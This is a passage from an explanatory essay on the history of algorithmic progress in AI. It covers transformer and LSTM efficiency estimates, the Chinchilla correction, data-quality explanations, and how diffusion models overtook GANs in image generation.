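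Part of that lag was the time needed to build tools for training on many chips. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes, far more than one graphics processor could hold. Brown and colleagues split matrix multiplications among chips and also placed different layers on different chips. Developing such software requires a large cluster even when it uses little computation, so few groups could have done it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that researchers developed ZeRO, a technique for splitting a model's training state across many chips, with negligible total compute but on hardware almost 600 times as powerful as the machine used for the transformer. A participant in the discussions summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021)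 compared training at this scale to particle accelerator experiments, which also need many kinds of specialist.

Stable training recipes mattered too, but most of them already existed. GPT-3 used GPT-2's initialisation and placement of normalisation, the step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. The team lowered the learning rate for larger models, increased the batch size gradually at the start and capped the size of each update. They didn't report what happened without each measure, so their results don't show how much each one contributed.

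*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020) provided the evidence that scaling would be worthwhile. It showed that a transformer's loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the exponent for compute as 0.050, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. The law was valuable because its regularity let developers use small training runs to predict the results of a large one. It was less reliable for deciding how to divide compute between model size and data, and later work found that GPT-3 had too little training data for its size.

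*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) traces the finding that performance improves predictably with scale to work from 2017. Opinion on scaling was still divided in 2020. Some researchers argued that it was the wrong path, pointing to a gain of only 1.5% on one benchmark after model size doubled. OpenAI had an advantage because Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who worked on the scaling laws, also helped plan GPT-3. The laws predicted loss, however, and the team could only call it plausible that learning from examples would also improve.

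Money was the remaining constraint. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019 and provided the cluster for GPT-3. Even so, when the team found a bug that had left some test material in the training data, they could not afford to retrain the model.

T5-11B helps separate these causes. Google trained it in 2019 with about a tenth of GPT-3's compute, so at least one other developer already had a training objective, a recipe and software that worked at that scale. The last tenfold increase probably depended more on money, and on confidence that the result would justify spending it, than on technical progress, although splitting 175 billion parameters across chips is harder than splitting 11 billion. The scale-up lag was about two years if it ended when a transformer first exceeded the compute of Google's 2016 ensemble, and three if it ended with GPT-3.

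Companies put these models into products at different speeds. In October 2019, a year after publishing BERT, Google announced that it was using the model in Search. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, using a newer model that it had trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

### Could the transformer have come much earlier?

The hardware of 2014 was good enough to train a small transformer. Bahdanau and colleagues ran their longest training for 252 hours on one Quadro K6000, a GPU similar to Nvidia's K40. At the 3.7 trillion operations per second that Vaswani and colleagues assume for a K40, that comes to 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, almost exactly the compute used to train the base transformer. Eight K40s could have trained the big transformer in about nine days.

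A research project needs more than one successful run. Barnett estimates that all the published transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or sixteen days on eight K40s. This excludes failed and unreported attempts, and the team mentions trying countless variants. Still, a well-equipped group could have done the work in 2014, even if it took several times as much compute.

The training recipe is a better reason to doubt that the transformer could have appeared much earlier. It used the Adam optimiser from 2014, residual connections from 2015 and layer normalisation from 2016. Google's trouble with deep LSTMs suggests that residual connections were important, but Vaswani and colleagues did not test the transformer without them or without layer normalisation. If both were necessary, the design could have appeared about a year sooner. If researchers could have found substitutes, it might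 have appeared in 2014 or 2015.

Hardware and software did hold some ideas back for longer. Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* describes a neural language model from 2003 whose full impact came roughly a decade later. Its inventors trained it on ordinary processors, without the libraries that now calculate the necessary derivatives automatically.

At an assumed speed of 2.8 trillion operations per second each, the 96 K80s that trained Google's translator could in principle have trained BERT-Large in 23 days and GPT-3 in 37 years. Inventing the transformer earlier might therefore have brought BERT forward, but training GPT-3 would still have required larger clusters and someone willing to pay for them, so the scale-up lag would have been longer.

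## How the transformer shows up in measured efficiency trends

One of the best-known charts of language-model performance, which tracks scores on Penn Treebank, shows no break around 2017 or 2018. A large, sudden gain from the transformer should have produced one. Penn Treebank is a collection of English text on which researchers have tested language models for many years. They report the results as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 2.3 has a perplexity of 10, so it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. In a 2021 online debate over whether AI advances gradually or in jumps, one side pointed out that scores had improved at roughly the same rate since at least 2014, and that the first transformers made no visible difference. GPT-3 did stand out, but only by about one or two years of ordinary progress.

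The other side replied that one can learn little about a model's abilities from its perplexity, so abilities might jump while perplexity falls smoothly. A simpler problem for measuring training efficiency is that the chart leaves out compute. If a new method matches the old record with a tenth of the compute and its developer stops there, the saving doesn't appear on the chart.

### What 231 language models can reveal

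Ho and colleagues did correct for compute, using the formula in which efficiency grows exponentially with publication date. They tried about 90 variants of it and tested each by removing one model from the data, fitting the variant to the rest and predicting the removed model's result. In their preferred variant, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

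Because the rate compounds, that interval covers a very wide range of total gains. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold, and one of 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold. Later work usually quotes a gain of 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, which is extrapolated from the central estimates. Ho and colleagues caution that they don't directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Anson Ho, a lead author of the study, has since reported in Epoch AI's newsletter that the code contained a bug, which made little difference, and that updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

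The basic formula can't produce a break in the rate of progress, so Ho and colleagues also fitted a version in which the rate could change at the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017 and marginal for the other years. If the transformer had caused a lasting acceleration, the 2018 cutoff should have shown it too, since very few transformers existed before then. The researchers had little data from before 2017, so a handful of early models may be responsible for the 2017 result. They warn that the test has low statistical power, so it could easily miss a moderate change.

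This test also detects only a change in the rate of progress. To check for a one-time jump, after which progress continues at its old pace, Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The best fit was a 4.6% reduction in the part of the loss that training can remove. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that achieving even this small reduction by scaling alone would take much more compute. They estimate that the transformer's gain is equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of all the algorithmic progress they estimate, or nearly two years' worth.

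The transformer's effect appears in the data when researchers look for it specifically, but the estimate is very imprecise. The method also almost rules out a gain that grows with compute, because it applies the same proportional reduction to small and large models. The estimated gain barely changes across a thousandfold increase in compute, from 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the effect of adding parameters and data changes over time. These predicted the missing results about as well as the preferred formula. The dataset is therefore compatible with both a steady stream of inventions and a few inventions whose benefits grow with scale.

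### Steps in image classification

Measuring efficiency against a fixed performance target requires no assumption about the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues measured how much less compute later models needed to match each of three earlier ones. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher, a large model from 2021. These trends can't show the arrival of the transformer because all three models are transformers themselves.

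Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet measurements begin in 2012, before most of the methods they compare were published, and they show efficiency rising in clear steps. Efficiency grew 44-fold by 2019. On a logarithmic scale, GoogLeNet accounts for 39% of that gain and MobileNet, three years later, for another 25%. The two ShuffleNets and EfficientNet account for the rest.

Five steps in seven years could still come from a fairly regular supply of inventions, and no single step dominates. Growing training budgets could not have smoothed this curve, because the target stayed the same. Language modelling, unlike image classification, may have had one much larger step.

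### Removing one improvement at a time

To find out which inventions produced the gains in language models, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that undo one improvement and measure how much worse the model performs. They started with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
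|---|---|
| Normalising a layer's input instead of its output | 1.87 |
| Training with AdamW instead of plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position signals | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of ordinary layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

None of these reaches a factor of 2, and they overlap. A modern transformer with all the improvements was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this loss, but multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, would give 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the car it was built for, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

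They then added published estimates for improvements they couldn't test well at this size. These are about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, up to 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is still only 76-fold, 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

The list leaves out many refinements, especially those made after 2023. But closing a 290-fold gap with 1.5-fold improvements would take fourteen more of them, even if their gains multiplied perfectly, and the ablations show that they don't. Gundlach and colleagues instead looked for improvements whose value rises with compute.

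### The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs ranging from 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture. They also trained a "retro" transformer without four refinements made since 2017, to see whether those refinements affected how performance changes with scale.

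The fitted curves for the modern and retro transformers are nearly parallel, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. The LSTM's exponent is 0.067, so its loss falls more slowly and the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The researchers estimate the lowest achievable loss at 1.9. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to get within 3.4 of that loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. At the compute typical of notable models in 2017, the curves imply an efficiency gain of about 77 times.

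Gundlach and colleagues describe this as slightly larger than earlier estimates, and credit Ho and colleagues with a figure of 60. But in their March 2024 text, Ho and colleagues estimate 7.2, based on 231 language models. The 60 probably comes from a 61-fold gain they cite from Hernandez and Brown, who compared a transformer with a 2014 network on English-to-French translation. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is ten times Ho and colleagues' central estimate and lies outside its confidence interval. It is closer to the 20-fold to 50-fold gain that Sanderson and colleagues estimate at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

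For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and divide the total gain over the LSTM as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

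The first two gains grow with compute, and together they make up 88% of the total. The 352-fold gain is for transformers without the later refinements and with the older balance of model size and data, so it isn't directly comparable with the 77-fold gain for 2017. A modern transformer without mixture-of-experts would have a roughly 1,700-fold gain in 2023.

These numbers come from the current version of the paper. The first version gave a total of 6,930, and some commentary still uses older figures. For example, Anson Ho's article for Epoch AI gives a gain of more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP, which is larger partly because it is for almost eight times as much compute.

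### The Chinchilla correction

The 3.7-fold gain comes from correcting a mistake in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which recommended that developers spend most of any extra compute on bigger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that demonstrated it, and call the older recommendation the Kaplan rule, after its first author. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the Kaplan team went wrong because they used small models, left some parameters out of their count and used the same learning-rate warm-up at every size.

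Gundlach and colleagues calculate the cost of this mistake by taking the Chinchilla loss formula as correct:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The Kaplan rule gives *N* and *D* for any amount of compute. Those values go into the formula to find the loss, and the last step is to work out how little compute would reach the same loss with the best balance. Their equations give these savings:

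| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests two reasons why the Kaplan rule wasn't corrected until 2022. The rule was as good as the correct one at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and researchers found it fairly soon afterwards. They also needed many expensive runs to find it.

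The larger figures in the table assume that developers followed the Kaplan rule exactly, but the biggest models of the period didn't. With GPT-3's compute, following the rule would have meant about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and the correction would have given an 11-fold gain. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, for which the same loss formula gives a gain of about 3-fold. Ho and colleagues similarly estimate a gain of 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 and 4-fold for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers followed, so the 3.7-fold figure is better read as a potential gain than an actual one.

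### Why one history gives several rates of progress

The measured rate of progress for the same models depends on what an analyst compares them with. In the mixture-of-experts example from Gundlach and colleagues, the rate is 63% a year compared with LSTMs and zero compared with dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token.

In 2017, a developer who went back from a modern dense transformer to an LSTM would have needed 77 times as much compute. That multiple grew by 63% a year and exceeded 1,400 by 2023, because training runs had grown and LSTMs make poorer use of extra compute. Going back from a mixture-of-experts model to a dense one would have doubled the compute needed in either year.

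A comparison with transformers that follow the Kaplan rule gives another rate. The gain from correcting that rule rises from 1.8-fold at 10²¹ FLOP to 7.3-fold at 10²³ FLOP. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, this looks like progress of about 50% a year, although the rule was corrected only once.

Byrnes concludes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of the method, which repeatedly counts the single switch to the transformer as new progress. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, or around 30% a year. He says he is not an expert, and he relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so his essay interprets their results but doesn't independently support them.

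But "artifact" is a little too strong, because a lab in 2023 saved far more compute by using a transformer than a lab in 2017 did, even though the increase required no new discoveries.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by its size and the 40 tokens of text they used per parameter. Their 2023 estimate is for 130,000 times as much compute. In an article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's main criticism is of this extrapolation, because the relation between scale and efficiency may itself change with scale. He adds that the experiments were so small because the team had little compute.

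The curves fit the measured points very closely, but that is weak evidence that they hold five orders of magnitude higher. Modest changes in the gap between the exponents can change the total to anywhere from 485 to nearly 36,000, but the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of it throughout that range. The conclusion that a few innovations dominate is therefore much safer than the estimated total of 3,360.

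The LSTM's exponent also depends on how well the researchers tuned the network. They tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes for each architecture. They also tested two-layer LSTMs, which did worse, and dropped a common technique against overfitting because the network did better without it. But many teams have spent years working out how to scale transformers, while hardly anyone has published on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. They note that researchers long considered plain stochastic gradient descent inherently worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found little difference with the right settings.

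The experiments could have put the LSTM at a disadvantage, because its error signal travelled back through only 32 tokens during training, while the transformer could use a context of 128. But 128 tokens is short by modern standards, which could also have limited the transformer, since transformers tend to gain more from long contexts than recurrent networks do. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

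Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture changes the exponent. Droppo and Elibol's *Scaling laws for acoustic models* (2021) also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, in speech models. But Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little difference between architectures. A direct test would be to train LSTMs with a hundred or a thousand times more compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, this would cost a large lab a modest amount, but it would have no use to the lab beyond answering the question.

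### How solid is the number to be explained?

The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360-fold. They attribute the gap to data, tokenizers, smaller innovations and errors in the exponents. If the published estimates for data and tokenizers are right, those two would account for most of the gap.

The comparison is inexact because Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000 as the gain between 2012 and 2023, while Ho and colleagues calculated it starting from 2014. At one halving every eight months, eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be 28-fold. The original estimate is so uncertain that either gap is well within the error, and coming close to 22,000 isn't strong confirmation of the new account.

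Parker Whitfill (2025) raises a more basic problem in *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*. The quality of a lab's methods may be correlated with how much compute it uses. If researchers publish small models only when their methods are unusually good, for example, small models will look better than they should, and extra compute will seem to help less than it does. An analyst who converts a year's improvement in loss into an equivalent amount of compute will then get too large a figure. The opposite correlation would make the figure too small.

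Published summaries of the critique differ on how large the bias could be. Gundlach and colleagues write that correcting for it might reduce estimated progress by about a factor of ten, from 22,000-fold to 2,200-fold. Their own account would then explain more progress than occurred. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho mentions ninefold slower growth. If this refers to the logarithmic rate, the total gain over the period would be only about 3-fold, which is very hard to reconcile with the experiments. Ho still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods and individual cases support that conclusion.

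Whitfill's criticism makes it harder to say how much historical progress the LSTM and transformer experiments have to explain. It doesn't affect the experiments themselves, in which the same team trained every model under similar conditions.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Efficiency could also have risen steadily because developers kept improving their training text. Ho and colleagues can't separate this from better algorithms, because a model may learn more from each token thanks to either one. In their fit, most of the progress comes from more efficient use of data, but Anson Ho considers this weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

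Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which Anson Ho and Byrnes both discuss, that the gains come mostly from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and synthetic text written by other models. They have also spent billions of dollars on material from human experts. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can save a lot of compute. Anson Ho reports for Epoch AI that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. However, this comparison leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. A lab that wants to surpass the best existing model can't get the same saving.

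Ordinary improvements in datasets seem to have been smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison by Li and colleagues (2024), who claim a 10-fold gain for their own dataset but found that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other. Newer datasets may do better, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a September 2026 essay by Patel and Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, for that possibility.

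The importance of data quality probably depends on how performance is measured. The 231 language models were tested on predicting Wikipedia articles and Penn Treebank text. A textbook-like dataset that helps a model answer science questions may not help it predict such text. Byrnes likewise thinks the benefits of better data appear mainly in benchmarks and applications rather than in perplexity. Better data therefore seems to explain less of the trend up to 2023 than of more recent trends based on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

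In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes applies his view to nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving could combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips better. Only the hardware figure rests on a measured trend. He chose the others to be plausible and to give the right product. Still, both models are transformers and the performance target is the same, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor growing training budgets can explain any of the saving. Excluding the hardware gain, the saving is about 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, which indicates substantial progress of other kinds.

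The two explanations also imply different outcomes when training compute stops growing. A gain that depends on scale should stop growing too, while developers can keep improving their data. Anson Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which he thinks fits better with improvements in data. He believes that both scale and data matter, and isn't sure that either explanation fits the numbers.

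### Where the smoothness comes from

We can use the results of Gundlach and colleagues to roughly estimate how much of the efficiency gain from the LSTM to the models of 2023 came gradually because compute grew. At 2017 compute, a modern transformer was 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, or about 58 times without the refinements made after 2017. As compute grew, that gain rose by 63% a year for six years, which multiplies it by 19. Refinements and mixture-of-experts multiply it by another 2.6. The total is about 2,800, which is close enough to their figure of 3,360 for a rough estimate.

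On a logarithmic scale, half of the gain was then available as soon as the transformer existed. A little over a third came from training bigger models, and this part would have looked smooth even with perfect data. Later inventions contributed about an eighth. If the smaller estimate by Ho and colleagues is right, only about a fifth of all progress was available immediately.

Something other than scaling must have hidden a gain as large as 58-fold. Staggered adoption is part of the explanation. Transformers make up about 45% of the sample that Ho and colleagues used, so a 58-fold gain raises the geometric average only about 6-fold.

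The remaining smoothness comes from the fitted formula and the shortage of data, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributes. Ho and colleagues assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few early models to estimate anything more detailed. When they allowed for breaks, the uncertainty was too large to tell a sudden gain from a gradual one. They also tried to measure progress with transformers excluded, which would have shown how quickly the older methods were improving. The central estimate was a halving time of 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full dataset, but the confidence interval was so wide that it included no progress.

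## Diffusion models from 2015 to 2022

Diffusion models create an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Researchers published the method in 2015, a year after attention, but it first beat the best existing image generators in 2019, 2020 or 2021, depending on the test. Most of the delay came before the method worked well, whereas the transformer outperformed competing models in the paper that introduced it and then took two or three years to reach very large training runs.

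### The method to beat and how to score it

The established method was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. Once trained, the generator makes an image in a single pass.

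This contest can be unstable. A generator may also suffer from mode collapse, producing only a few kinds of image and ignoring the rest of the training data. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed a training method to reduce these problems and a new score for generated images, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID).

To calculate it, one runs real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and records the features it computes for each image. If *m* is the average of those features and *C* their covariance (how much they vary, separately and together), then

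FID = ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖² + Tr(*C*₁ + *C*₂ − 2(*C*₁*C*₂)^½)

where 1 stands for the real images, 2 for the generated ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the averages differ by 3 and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10. Lower is better. A generator that makes superb pictures of one dog breed still scores badly on a varied dataset, because its features vary too little.

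### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling real images. In the notation of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the image after *t* steps of added noise is

*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ × *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

Here *x*₀ is the original image, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* rises. With their schedule of 1,000 steps, the image's weight √ᾱₜ is about 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at the end, when the result is almost pure noise.

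Each round of training picks a random image, a random step number and random noise ε, then mixes the image and noise according to this formula. The network receives the mixture and the step number and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared difference between its prediction and ε. Because the formula gives the mixture at any step directly, training doesn't have to simulate the earlier steps.

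To generate an image, a program starts with pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the image, and the program subtracts a small part of that prediction and adds a little fresh noise, until it reaches step 0. The steps are small because undoing a little noise is a simple prediction problem. Going from noise to a picture in one step is much harder, since countless pictures could be the answer.

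### What the 2015 version could do

In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) took the idea behind diffusion models from statistical physics. They wanted a model that could represent complicated data while keeping probabilities easy to calculate, so they judged it mainly by the probability it gave to unseen images. On artificial pictures of overlapping circles, it scored 1.489 bits per pixel, beating the previous record of 1.244. On handwritten digits, it scored 317, close to a GAN's 325 and not far from the estimated 349 for a perfect model. Most of the image models used 1,000 steps.

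These results are a poor measure of how good the 2015 method's generated photographs looked. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song and Ermon (2019) write that the method and its relatives tended to produce blurry images, and that the method was hard to scale because it had to simulate chains of thousands of steps during training. As late as 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel knew of no demonstration that diffusion models could generate high-quality samples.

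### 2019 and 2020: the missing pieces

Song and Ermon instead trained a network to estimate the score, the direction in which an image should change to become more probable. Following the score from a random starting point should lead to a realistic image. But realistic images make up a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and the network has no examples to learn from elsewhere. Song and Ermon therefore added noise to the training images at ten different strengths, so that the noisiest versions covered many more of the possible arrangements. Generating an image took 1,000 steps, 100 at each strength, from the strongest to the weakest. With only one weak noise level, the method failed to produce reasonable images.

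On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs 32 pixels across, their model had an FID of 25.3 (lower is better), compared with 21.7 for SNGAN, a GAN from 2018. After four years with little visible progress, this family of methods was nearly competitive with GANs.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel then showed that predicting noise in a diffusion model is closely related to estimating the score. They also simplified the loss. The original formula, which follows from probability theory, puts a lot of weight on steps with very little noise. Equal weights let the network concentrate on the harder steps. They measured the following FIDs on CIFAR-10:

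| What the network predicts | Original weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the slightly cleaner image | 13.22 | Training unstable |
| The noise | 13.51 | 3.17 |

Predicting the noise didn't help with the original weights, and equal weights didn't work without it. Researchers who tried only one of these changes would have had no reason to continue, which may help explain why the combination took five years to find. The network, a U-Net with attention added at one resolution, also mattered. A U-Net shrinks an image to capture its overall structure, then enlarges it while keeping the details. Even with the original loss, this network scored about half the FID of Song and Ermon's model.

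The resulting model, DDPM, still needed 1,000 passes through the network for every image. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) reports that DDPM took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 small images on one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, while a GAN took less than a minute. Generating the same number of images 256 pixels across could take nearly 1,000 hours. This slowed research as well as use, because researchers commonly generate tens of thousands of images to calculate one FID.

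DDIM speeds up image generation from a network that has already been trained. At each step, it uses the predicted noise to estimate the finished image, then mixes some of that noise back in to produce a much less noisy image than the one it started with. This lets it skip most of the steps. It produced good images in roughly 20 to 100 steps, 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM. Even with a 50-fold speedup, 50,000 small images would take 24 minutes, so GANs remained far faster.

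### 2021 and 2022: guidance, compression and public release

By early 2021, diffusion models were ahead of GANs on small images but behind on large, varied ones. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) suspected that they were behind because researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures and because GANs could give up some diversity for more convincing images.

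They dealt with the first by testing changes to the U-Net. Using attention at more resolutions and with more heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), together with a building block borrowed from BigGAN, a leading GAN, lowered the FID from 13.2 to 10.2 on ImageNet photographs 128 pixels across. For the second, they used classifier guidance. A separate classifier, trained on noisy images, estimates the probability that an unfinished image *x* belongs to the desired class *y*. At each step, guidance moves the average of the model's prediction by

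*s* × Σ × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the class more probable, Σ is the variance of the step, and *s* sets the strength of the guidance. At 256 pixels, guidance cut the FID from 10.94 to 4.59 without retraining the diffusion model. The model took 250 steps per image, but at 128 pixels a version that took only 25 steps matched BigGAN-deep.

Guidance also had a precedent. In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues showed how to steer each step with a second probability function and used this to fill in missing parts of images.

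In December 2021, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* reduced the computation needed for each step rather than the number of steps. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion process runs on that grid, and the autoencoder turns the result back into pixels. The model also used cross-attention, which lets the image network use information from another input, such as a text prompt.

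OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which uses diffusion to create images from text, in April 2022 and opened it to everyone in September. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model that people could download and run on a home graphics card. The model compresses a 512 × 512 pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, so the diffusion network handles 48 times fewer numbers.

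### Was the overtaking a jump?

CIFAR-10 has the longest series of comparable scores. The table covers unconditional models, which generate images without a class label. Most of the figures come from comparisons by Song and Ermon and by Ho, Jain and Abbeel. The later figures come from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), which introduced NCSN++, and *Score-Based Generative Modeling with Critically-Damped Langevin Diffusion* (2021), which introduced CLD-SGM.

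| Date | Model | Type | FID | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WGAN-GP | GAN | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| 2018 | SNGAN | GAN | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| 2018 | MoLM | Relative of GANs | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| July 2019 | NCSN (Song and Ermon) | Score-based | 25.3 | 18.9 |
| Early 2020 | SNGAN-DDLS | GAN | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| June 2020 | StyleGAN2-ADA, first version | GAN | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| June 2020 | DDPM | Diffusion | 3.17 | 3.17 |
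| November 2020 | NCSN++ | Score-based | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 2021 | LSGM | Diffusion | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| December 2021 | CLD-SGM | Score-based | 2.23 | 2.10 |

Diffusion and score-based models improved eightfold in eleven months, but when they took the lead, the record fell by only 3%. We would expect this when results for a new method are published while it is still catching up. The largest drop in the table came from a GAN. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to stop the discriminator from overfitting to a small training set, and reported that it lowered the CIFAR-10 record from 5.59 to 2.42. Those two figures are probably for models that receive class labels, since the paper's first version reported 2.67 with labels and 3.26 without. Judging by the same two figures, the table also seems to miss some intermediate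 GANs and exaggerate the drop in June 2020.

Evidence is weaker for the faster progress that should follow when a new method overtakes an old one. The record improved by 31% within five months of DDPM, then by only 5% over the next year. Perhaps such small images left little room for further improvement.

The overtaking of 2021 took place on larger images. Dhariwal and Nichol compare their models with the best earlier ones:

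| Dataset and image width | Best GAN | Best earlier diffusion model | Dhariwal and Nichol | Fall from best GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms, 256 | 2.35 | 4.24 | 1.90 | 19% |
| Cats, 256 | 7.25 | 17.1 | 5.57 | 23% |
| ImageNet, 128 | 3.36 | – | 2.97 | 12% |
| ImageNet, 256 | 6.95 | 11.30 | 3.94 | 43% |
| ImageNet, 512 | 8.43 | – | 3.85 | 54% |

The apparent jump at 256 and 512 pixels on ImageNet comes from scores that combine guidance with a second diffusion model that enlarges the image, and the GAN they beat, BigGAN-deep, belonged to a family that dates from 2018. At 128 pixels, where a stronger GAN was available for comparison, FID fell by only 12%. GANs had improved much more at that resolution in 2018, when *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan) introduced BigGAN and cut the best FID from 18.65 to 7.4.

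The switch to diffusion therefore mostly continued earlier progress, with a real jump on the hardest images. Its timing also varied with image size. Diffusion took the lead at 32 pixels in June 2020, was already ahead at 64 pixels before Dhariwal and Nichol's paper, and took the lead at 128 pixels and above in May 2021. An average over all these tests would have shown diffusion overtaking the earlier method gradually, over most of a year.

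### Where FID misleads

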